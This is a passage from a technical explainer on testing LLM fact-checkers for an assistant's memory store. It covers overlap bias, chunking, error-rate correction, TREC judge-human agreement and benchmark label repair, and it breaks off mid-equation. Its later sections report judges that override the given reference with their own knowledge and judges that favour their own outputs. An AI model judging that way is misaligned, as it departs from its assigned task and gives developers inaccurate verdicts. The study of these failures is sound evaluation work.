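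### Accepting copied words and rejecting paraphrases

These error rates are uneven partly because checkers respond to shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured shared wording with ROUGE-2 precision, the share of a claim's pairs of neighboring words that also appear in the document. For example, Dana told her assistant, "I might move to Lyon in May if the job comes through". The unsupported entry "Dana is moving to Lyon in May" scores 50%, because three of its six word pairs ("to Lyon", "Lyon in" and "in May") appear in her message. The entry "Dana's relocation depends on her being hired" is supported but scores zero.

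Godbole and Jia sorted the claims for each type of task into five groups by this score. All five checkers tended to accept unsupported claims with high overlap and reject supported claims with low overlap. For summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the groups with the most overlap. A sentence copied from the source with one detail wrong therefore has a good chance of passing, while a correct paraphrase may fail.

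In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Checkers did better on summaries that were easy for this classifier than on the others. They also report that some checkers' scores changed more after harmless rewording than after the correction of a factual error, and that adding sentences with no content could raise the scores most checkers gave.

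Hobbs and Hinson's system still accepted only 65% of the supported claims in a set of heavily paraphrased one-sentence summaries. On a set of longer news summaries, which tend to be right except for one detail, one of the system's decision models caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. The full system caught 33, partly because it checks each sentence separately.

Word overlap is an especially poor sign that a memory entry is supported. An extraction model often reuses the user's words but leaves out a qualifier, and the omission barely changes ROUGE-2 precision or the result of FActScore's masked-token test. A developer who tests a checker on memory should include such entries, along with correct entries worded differently from the user's statements.

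### Why chunking leads to more rejections

Checkers that split a long document into chunks accept a claim if any chunk supports it, so having more chunks might create more chances to accept a claim wrongly. To test this, Godbole and Jia ran the 7B MiniCheck on documents of more than 500 words, once with the whole document and once with chunks of about 500 words.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted, whole document | Supported claims accepted, chunks | Unsupported claims rejected, whole document | Unsupported claims rejected, chunks |
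|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 91.6% | 83.8% | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| Council meetings | 90.6% | 82.0% | 63.7% | 69.6% |
| Wikipedia claims | 84.4% | 63.3% | 86.5% | 90.6% |

Chunking made the checker reject more claims, both supported and unsupported. On average, it called claims supported 6% less often. For the interviews, the share of claims it rejected rose from 17% to 25%, but balanced accuracy hardly changed, from 72.1 to 72.0.

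The main reason is that some claims need evidence from distant parts of a document. For example, "Dana works in Lille" needed evidence from two sessions, because she named her hospital in one and its city in another. To find such claims, Godbole and Jia compared each claim's word overlap with the whole document to its overlap with the best single chunk. Where the whole document had more overlap, chunking turned more than 10% of "supported" verdicts into "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

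Splitting can also prevent some wrong acceptances. Suppose Dana mentions her sister early in a conversation and says much later that she herself is a nurse. The whole text may mislead a checker that relies on shared wording, because it contains all the important words in "Dana's sister is a nurse", whereas no single chunk does.

The extra chances of a wrong acceptance probably matter little here because most chunks are unrelated to the claim, so the checker easily rejects it. Each document also yields only a few chunks. A year of conversations could yield hundreds, many about the same few topics, and wrong acceptances could then add up. Giving a checker more text at once usually helps. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025), most of the six checkers did better with more retrieved text, although the benefit varied between subjects.

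### Correcting a reported error rate

A developer who knows a checker's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) can use simple algebra to correct the checker's reported error rate. Suppose a store has 1,000 claims, 10% of them unsupported, and the checker has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.6.

| | Claims | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Supported | 900 | 90 | 810 |
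| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The checker flags 150 claims, of which only 60 are unsupported, and reports an error rate of 15%. If u is the true unsupported share and f is the flagged share, the formula from Collot and colleagues becomes

f = TNR · u + (1 − TPR) · (1 − u).

Solving for u gives

u = (f − (1 − TPR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1) = (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.10,

which is the true 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It corrects the total but doesn't identify the errors. Of the 150 flagged claims, 90 are still sound, and 40 unsupported claims are still in the store.

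The result depends heavily on the two rates being right. If the true TPR is 0.95, the checker flags 105 claims, and a developer who still uses 0.9 in the formula gets an error rate of 1%. If the true TPR is 0.85, the estimate is 19%. A mistake in the TNR changes the estimate less here. If the true TNR is 0.5, the estimate is 8%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where wrongly flagged items matter most when violations are rare.

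### How well the corrections worked

Godbole and Jia tried the formula on the 7B MiniCheck's verdicts for RAGTruth, which has texts by six models. They estimated the checker's rates from the human labels for one model, used them to correct the reported error rates of the other five, and repeated this for each model in turn. They also tried replacing the checker's normal cutoff of 0.5 with either the cutoff at which the flagged share of the labeled texts equals their true error rate or the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy.

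The table gives the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points. The open-model column averages the paper's results for the three Llama models and Mistral, excluding runs that used rates from GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4.

| Texts | No correction | Formula | Formula, rates from open models | Cutoff matched to error rate | Cutoff for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
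| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. Most of the added error came from the runs that used GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, because these models made very few errors. Only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, so the estimate of the TNR was based on only a few claims. With that estimate, the other models' corrected rates were off by 65.6 points on average.

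In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose the labeled sample contains only five unsupported claims and the checker happens to catch one. The developer would estimate a TNR of 0.2, and the formula would return 50% instead of 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when TPR + TNR − 1 is small. Godbole and Jia advise against estimating the rates from the system with the fewest errors. With rates from the open models, the formula helped on three of the four parts.

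Matching the cutoff to the error rate helped on all four. But this method relies on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelling out, and whether they do depends on the share of unsupported claims. Suppose a developer tunes a checker on a store where 10% of the claims are unsupported, and the checker has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.55. It flags exactly 10% of the claims in that store as unsupported. With the same rates, it would flag 20% in a store where the true share is 30%, and 6% in a store where the true share is 2%.

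Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four parts, because balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones. In the example, a cutoff that changes both rates to 0.8 raises balanced accuracy from 75% to 80%, but it also raises the number of flagged claims from 150 to 260, which moves the reported error rate further from the true 10%.

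A developer who mainly wants to catch unsupported entries can set the cutoff for that purpose. Goo and colleagues do this with *conformal calibration*. With 99 labeled unsupported claims, they would sort the checker's scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the cutoff. Flagging every new claim at or below that score catches an unsupported one with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee doesn't limit how many supported claims the checker flags, and it holds only if the new unsupported claims resemble the labeled ones. If the new ones are harder to detect, the developer needs new labels.

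### Using the formula on new data

Unlike a matched cutoff, the formula still works when the share of unsupported claims changes, as long as the TPR and TNR stay the same. Lee and colleagues found that it remained unbiased after such shifts, while some rival methods did not. But the TPR and TNR often change between datasets and between systems, as they did on ExpertQA, so rates from news summaries are a poor basis for correcting the error rate of a memory store.

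A checker that flags almost nothing is also hard to correct, because the store may be clean or the checker may be unable to detect its errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a study of customer transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the data.

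A developer with a single store may do better to skip the correction. Suppose the developer can collect 200 human labels for a store of 1,000 claims. If the developer uses them to estimate the checker's rates, with 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. If the developer instead ignores the checker and has people label 200 randomly chosen claims from the store, the margin is about 4 points. Estimating the checker's rates makes more sense when the developer can reuse them for many stores, after confirming on a few that the rates are the same.

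## Agreement between model judges and human judges

Every score so far, including the corrected error rates, relies on human labels being correct. But people overlook evidence and disagree about what counts as support, so when a checker and a person judge a memory entry differently, either one may be wrong.

### GPT-4o and the assessors at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of evaluations for search systems. In 2024, one track tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages and writes an answer that cites them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on 10,907 pairs of an answer sentence and the first passage it cites. The answers came from 45 systems and covered 36 topics from Bing's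 search logs.

Both judges labeled each pair "full support" if the passage supports everything in the sentence, "partial support" if it supports only some of it, and "no support" if it supports none of it. On 22 of the topics, the assessors worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 pairs. The study reports some of the cells in the table below, and the rest are calculated from its totals.

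| Assessors' label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial support | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| No support | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |
| Total | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o gave a more generous label than the assessors to 31% of the pairs and a stricter one to 13%. In the most common disagreement, it chose "partial support" where the assessors chose "no support". Cohen's kappa calculated from this table is 0.33.

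A memory system usually has to either keep an entry or reject it, so it needs only two labels. If partial support counts as unsupported, as it does in LLM-AggreFact, agreement at TREC rises to 74%. Much of the disagreement was therefore over whether a sentence had partial support or none, which doesn't matter to a system that would reject it in both cases. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy against the TREC assessors is also 74%, close to the 75.3% that GPT-4 scored on LLM-AggreFact.

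The two judges agreed much more closely on whole systems. Thakur and colleagues gave each sentence 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support, then averaged the points for each system. They compared the two judges' rankings using *Kendall's tau*, the share of system pairs that both judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was above 0.79. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the judges agree on the order of about 90% of the pairs, so they would disagree on roughly 100 of the 990 pairs among 45 systems.

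As with FActScore, the scores can be wrong even when the ranking is good. Over all 6,742 pairs, GPT-4o's labels give an average score of 64%, while the assessors' labels give 53%.

### What happens when people see the model's label first

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before they chose their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to 0.57. People tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*, so the higher agreement may not be better evidence for GPT-4o. If the two sets of topics were equally hard, seeing the label removed more than a third of the disagreements the assessors would otherwise have had with GPT-4o.

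They may have done so because the label made them look again and find evidence they had missed, or because accepting it was easier. The 72% is consistent with either explanation, and some of the rise may be due to the different topics rather than the labels. Agreement improved most on close calls. The share of pairs that GPT-4o labeled "partial support" and the assessors labeled "no support" fell from 15.1% to about 8.5%. But the share that GPT-4o labeled "full support" and the assessors labeled "no support" rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.3%.

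Claims with known answers can help show whether a model's verdicts make human judges more accurate or merely anchor them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) hid such claims among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports. Four out of five hidden claims contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of reviewing the verdicts and reasons of increasingly capable AI agents, they judged 90.9% correctly.

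People can become more accurate after seeing a model's work, at least when it includes reasons they can check. The specialists also had more time with the claims in the later rounds, which may explain some of the gain. Their task was harder than checking a memory entry because they had to search the scientific literature instead of reading one conversation. A developer could run a similar test by planting errors in some entries and showing reviewers a wrong label for a few of them. If reviewers accept planted errors more often when the entries are labeled "supported", they are anchoring on the label.

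### A third opinion on 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues also asked another person to judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, about 15 from each topic. This third judge sided with GPT-4o more often:

| How the assessors had worked | Third judge matched the assessors | Matched GPT-4o | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 31% | 51% | 18% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 37% | 52% | 11% |

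The researchers conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the third judge, a single person who was lenient. This judge gave "full support" to 50% of the disputed pairs, whereas the assessors had given "no support" to 47% and GPT-4o "partial support" to about half. A stricter third judge might have sided with the assessors.

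The experiment gives a rough upper limit on how well two people agree. Suppose the third judge would have accepted every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared. On the topics where the assessors worked from scratch, the third judge would then agree with the assessors on about 70% of all pairs and with GPT-4o on about 78%. The real figures cannot be higher. GPT-4o's 56% agreement with the assessors is therefore better compared with 70% than with 100%.

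A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, judged the same disputed pairs with the same prompt. On the topics where the assessors had worked from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. These values cover only disputed pairs, so they aren't comparable with the 0.33 for the whole set. But they show that models can share judging tendencies that people don't have, so a developer shouldn't treat a second LLM's agreement as independent confirmation.

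GPT-4o and the human judges made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes missed details at the end of a sentence and labeled the whole sentence "full support". It also chose "partial support" when a passage was on the right subject but supported nothing in the sentence.

The assessors mostly made mistakes by reading too quickly. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, even though the passage gave those ages. Assessors also sometimes found support where there was none. One found full support for a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles in a passage that, as quoted in the study, never mentions him. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors in such cases relied on what they already knew.

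Both problems matter for memory. People who skim a passage of 500 to 1,000 characters will miss more in months of conversation, so a developer should ask them to mark the message that supports each entry. GPT-4o would probably rate "Dana is moving to Lyon in May" as partially supported, because the city and month are right. If partial support gets half credit, that entry would add 0.5 points to the store's score, even though it could lead the assistant to book a removal van.

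### Newer judges at TREC 2025

TREC repeated the comparison with newer models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, with human assessors on 17 topics. The model's ranking of the systems was again close to the assessors'. It was also again more lenient, giving every system a higher average support score per sentence than the assessors did.

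GPT-OSS was more generous to some systems than to others. The assessors gave two systems nearly equal scores, 48.7% and 48.4%, while GPT-OSS gave them 56.7% and 79.3%. High agreement across more than 50 systems can hide such a disagreement, which could mislead a developer who compares only two memory systems.

Another track, RAGTIME, tested reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with the assessors on 1,000 pairs of sentences and cited documents. The model's precision and recall were both about 81%. The organizers also rechecked a small sample of the assessors' labels and agreed with the assessors about as often as GPT-5 Mini did, which shows how much agreement one could reasonably expect.

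GPT-5 Mini was strict, so model judges are not always lenient. The track's automatic scoring used an older model, Llama 3 70B, which was far more lenient. It judged 96% of one system's sentences to be supported, compared with 56% in the mostly human labels. Its ranking of the systems by support had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.66 with the human ranking.

Agreement on rankings also depends on the task. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge, from a third TREC track, that checks whether a text covers the points in a rubric. The tau between its rankings and people's was 0.68 for lists of questions and 0.87 for reports.

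### Repairing a benchmark

Seo and colleagues looked for errors in the human labels. They drew examples from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three others, and had an LLM remove claims that nobody could verify out of context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." In a test on 100 claims from each dataset, this deliberately strict filter removed 71 each from the interviews and the council meetings, the two sources most like an assistant's conversations. The results therefore apply best to memory entries that make sense on their own.

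After this and some balancing, 1,749 examples remained. The researchers then looked for bad labels in three stages:

1. Four LLMs (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every example and gave reasons. The researchers kept the 40% in which at least one verdict differed from the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' reasoning for completeness, for logical coherence and for faithfulness to the document. Only examples that passed all three tests went on, which left 344.
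3. Five of the researchers checked these by hand, two to an example. They decided whether the model's reasoning was right and whether anything about the case was debatable.

They concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 159 examples were ambiguous, and the model had made a mistake in the remaining 68. They created *ClearFacts* by correcting the wrong labels and moving the ambiguous examples, with their original labels, to *GrayFacts*. ClearFacts has 897 supported and 693 unsupported examples, compared with about 870 of each in the original set, so most of the disputed labels had been "unsupported". As at TREC, the models judged claims to be supported more often than the human annotators did.

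The table shows how some of the nine checkers scored when given an instruction but no worked examples. Scores are *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, and each checker's rank among the nine is in brackets.

| Checker | Before repair | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| 7B MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 (1) |
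| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth because the others gained more from the repair. Its exact rank is uncertain, since R1-Llama is only half a point ahead and the margin of error is about two points either way. The 4.2-point gap to o1 is clearer, but it comes from the three added datasets, two of which require several steps of reasoning. On the LLM-AggreFact examples alone, MiniCheck still led o1 after the repair, 86.7 to 85.4.

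Later work supports the general warning about small differences. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) attributes most failures on every dataset it covers to annotation problems. It suggests that gaps below five points of accuracy may reflect label noise. The leading systems on LLM-AggreFact differ by much less than that.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous examples by their main cause. Another 2.5% didn't fit any of the four kinds.

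| Kind | Share | Example from the benchmark | Example from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the text is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The document mentions only "Richardson", but the claim is about Terry Richardson. | Dana says "Marc drove me home after my shift", and the entry reads "Dana's colleague Marc drove her home". |
| Linguistic: the words have more than one reasonable reading | 29.6% | A company says "It was a joke, and no offense was meant", and the claim is that it apologized. | Dana says "I'm off dairy at the moment", and the entry reads "Dana follows a dairy-free diet". |
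| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact that the text leaves out | 20.1% | The document lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim calls it the Spanish ñ. | Dana says she is allergic to amoxicillin, and the entry reads "Dana is allergic to a type of penicillin". |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The document gives an average of 197.9 pounds, and the claim is "around 198 pounds". | Dana says her shifts last eleven and a half hours, and the entry reads "Dana works 12-hour shifts". |

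Careful readers can disagree about all four memory entries, and rereading won't settle it, so the developer has to decide what the system should accept. The system could reasonably accept the amoxicillin entry, because the missing fact is standard medical knowledge, and reject the dairy entry, because "at the moment" may mean only a week.

Without such rules, whether a fact counts as supported depends on the choice of checker. MiniCheck accepted 31% of the 16 numerical cases in GrayFacts, while o1, given worked examples, accepted 94%. The two were much closer on the contextual cases, where MiniCheck accepted 63% and o1 accepted 60%.

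Another option is to give ambiguous claims their own label, as the benchmark in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) does. This lets the human labels record the ambiguity, but models may not learn to use the extra label well. In the 2026 comparison of fact-checking systems, models scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the label "conflicting evidence". A memory system could instead ask the user about entries that two careful readers disagree on.

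### How the repair can favor models

The researchers inspected only examples in which at least one of the four models disagreed with the label, so they missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 1,000 examples are mislabeled, and the researchers find every wrong label that the model under test disagrees with.

| | Examples | Counted as correct before repair | Counted as correct after repair | Really correct |
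|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, right verdict | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Right label, wrong verdict | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, model disagrees with it | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong label, model agrees with it | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 860 | 840 |

The model's true accuracy is 84%, but it measures 82% with the original labels and 86% with the repaired ones. Removing ambiguous examples also raises measured accuracy, because the search mainly finds examples that would have counted against the models.

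The low scores on GrayFacts are partly due to the same selection. Each example was included because at least one of the four models rejected the original label and gave convincing reasons. Models that resemble those four will reject these labels too. A coin toss would match about half of the labels, while o1's macro F1 is 9.4 and Llama 3.1 8B's is 13.5. The lower score doesn't mean that o1 handles ambiguity worse. Seo and colleagues suggest that scores are also low because the original datasets followed different conventions for unclear cases.

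Comparing models with each other gives better evidence that these examples are hard, because the comparison doesn't depend on the labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

As precautions, the researchers left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, had two people check each example, and reviewed many of the cases on which the two disagreed. They acknowledge that errors may remain in the examples they didn't inspect, although preliminary experiments suggested there were few. They also warn against applying their figure of 16% bad or ambiguous examples to the original datasets.

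These precautions don't remove the bias completely. The ranking still includes close relatives of the selecting models, such as o1 and two other Llama models, and the disputed pairs at TREC showed how similar different LLMs' verdicts can be. The people who checked the examples read a model's reasoning first, so they faced the same risk of anchoring as the TREC assessors. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help but warned them not to trust it fully. A stronger test would have people label a random sample of the 1,405 uninspected examples without seeing any model's answer. Anyone who repairs the labels for a memory test should include such a sample.

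### Why worked examples help

*Few-shot prompting* means including a few solved cases in the prompt. Seo and colleagues used nine cases, three each for supported, unsupported and contradicted claims, with the reasoning written out. On ClearFacts, this raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7, GPT-4o's from 83.3 to 87.3 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9.

This result doesn't depend on the repaired labels. On the LLM-AggreFact examples, few-shot prompting put o1 ahead of MiniCheck both before and after the repair:

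| Checker | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| o1, no examples | 77.3 | 85.4 |
| 7B MiniCheck | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| o1, nine examples | 84.6 | 90.9 |

The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because the two prompts also had different instructions. The prompt without examples told the model to accept a claim that the document strongly implies. The few-shot prompt told it to reject a claim if any information in it is missing from the document. With the few-shot prompt, o1 accepted about 60% of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts, down from about 86%.

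Stricter instructions would help a lenient model and could hurt one that is already strict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this pattern. It accepted only about 56% of the ambiguous claims without examples in its prompt and 39% with them, and its score on the repaired LLM-AggreFact data fell from 88.1 to 86.2. The choice of examples mattered little for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

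In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) later used ClearFacts to test methods that split claims before checking them, using recent open models. They describe checking the whole claim directly as a strong baseline on ClearFacts.

A developer can use the same method to give a memory checker its rules. The prompt could state that a plan doesn't support a settled fact, then show Dana's message about Lyon with the verdict "unsupported" and the reason. Another example could show the amoxicillin entry with the verdict "supported". The developer should then test the prompt on different entries that people have labeled under the same rules without seeing the checker's verdicts.

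## Judges that follow their own knowledge or favour their own outputs

LLM judges sometimes break the most basic rule of checking, which is to judge by the reference alone. When the reference conflicts with what a judge learned in training, the judge may give the verdict that fits its training. A different problem can arise when the same model writes the memory entries and checks them, because many LLM judges rate their own text more favorably than other judges do.

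### Swapping the reference answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested judges on a simple task. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a different answer. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they changed it from Shere Khan, the tiger, to Bing Russell, an American actor. Each question gives four tests:

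| | Candidate says Shere Khan | Candidate says Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Incorrect | Correct |

A judge can pass all four tests by comparing names. The questions came from four datasets: about 1,000 each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, which covers science, and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. In a *random swap*, the new reference was an answer of the same type taken from another question, such as one person for another. In a *plausible swap*, the new reference was a wrong but believable answer written by GPT-5.

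The study covered 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. With the original references, all scored at least 92% in the random-swap tests. The table shows how many percentage points some of them lost when the reference changed.

| Judge | Random, NQ-Open | Random, PopQA | Random, FreshQA | Random, SciQ | Plausible, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
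| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

On SciQ, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is worse than chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. On NQ-Open, for example, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 lost more than the 7-billion one. But GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset. The reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B, which works through a problem before it answers, also lost far less than the ordinary version, though the reasoning version of the smaller Qwen 3 4B still lost 40 points on SciQ.

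The judges also failed in opposite ways, as the results for random swaps on SciQ show:

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the swapped reference | Rejected the true answer, which contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning version | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o mostly rejected false answers that matched the reference. Qwen 3 4B accepted true answers that contradicted the reference, and so did GPT-5 in most of its few errors. In a memory check, accepting claims this way would let unsupported entries into the store.

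### Is prior knowledge the cause?

As a control, Lee and colleagues had each judge answer the questions itself. Where its answer differed from the original reference, they used that answer as the swapped reference. For example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state is "separationism", but GPT-4o answered "secularism", so "secularism" became the new reference. With these references, the drop on NQ-Open nearly vanished, which shows that the judges could follow a changed reference when it matched their own answer.

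On the control questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's own answer, so the judges should have done worse with it than with the swapped one. Their accuracy was about the same with both, perhaps because they are less confident in their wrong answers. Two other results fit this explanation. Accuracy dropped more when a famous person was swapped in than when an obscure one was, and it dropped less for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change.

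### What prompting repaired

The researchers tried to repair GPT-4o with different prompts. The table again gives the points lost.

| Prompt | Random, NQ-Open | Random, SciQ | Plausible, NQ-Open | Plausible, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 15.6 | 26.6 |
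| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 8.1 | 17.8 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 42.7 | 65.4 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The explicit instruction helped in every column but left more than half of each drop in place. Worked examples, which had raised GPT-4o's score on ClearFacts, did little here. Reasoning helped when the swapped answer was believable, but on these two datasets it hurt when the answer was absurd. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had explicitly rejected the reference. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

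### Are stronger models more exposed?

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) compared GPT-4o's grades with human annotators' grades on 50 answers to questions about a passage. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 between the annotators. If correct and incorrect answers were equally common, GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on about five answers and the annotators disagreed with each other on two or three, so the difference in kappa comes from very few answers. The researchers read the disagreements and found that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge.

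In their example, the question is whether one can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer is yes. The passage, deliberately made implausible using a model, recommends sandpaper and motor oil. The answer under test repeats this advice and says most tooth pain can be treated at home. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although the judge's task was to compare the answer with the reference.

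Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make this problem worse, but their evidence comes from GPT-5.2 answering questions, not judging answers. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its knowledge, the largest gap among six models. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it made the opposite error of following the passage too much, and its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage offered a plausible alternative. GPT-5's results as a judge are more direct evidence, and they suggest the problem is smaller in newer models.

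### Which memory entries are at risk

A model has no prior knowledge of Dana's address, so nothing in its training conflicts with what she says about it. A conflict can arise when an entry connects her life to things the model knows about. Lee and colleagues didn't test fact verification, so the last column below is an inference from their results.

| Kind of knowledge | Dana's words | Entry | Correct verdict | Likely mistake |
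|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | "My brother-in-law has started at Airbus" | Dana's brother-in-law works in Toulouse | Unsupported | Accepting it, because Airbus has its headquarters there |
| Places | "I work at Saint-Luc, here in Lille" | Dana works in Lille | Supported | Rejecting it, because a well-known Saint-Luc hospital is in Brussels |
| Medicines | "I take my levothyroxine with breakfast" | Dana takes her levothyroxine with breakfast | Supported | Rejecting it, because doctors usually advise taking this thyroid drug on an empty stomach |
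| What is typical | "I'm a nurse on Ward 6" | Dana works some weekends | Unsupported | Accepting it, because most hospital nurses do |

If current judges resemble GPT-5, they are more likely to make the two wrong acceptances than the two wrong rejections. The model that accepted "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian" in FActScore's tests made the same kind of mistake.

The checker should be allowed to use background knowledge to interpret Dana's words, but not to add facts about her life. Without any background knowledge, it couldn't recognize amoxicillin as a type of penicillin. Under this rule, "Dana's brother-in-law works for an aircraft maker" passes and the entry about Toulouse fails.

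A developer can test this by adapting the swap experiment. The checker judges "Dana works in Lille" against the real conversation and against a copy in which Dana says "here in Arras", and its verdict should change from "supported" to "unsupported". For the weekend entry, the developer could add a message in which Dana says she never works weekends. If the checker still accepts the entry, it isn't using the conversation.

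### Separating self-preference from quality

If a judge gives its own answers the highest scores, they may simply be the best answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two explanations with human scores. They fit this equation to the scores from judge j:

score = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · own + λ_f · family + η_d + error.

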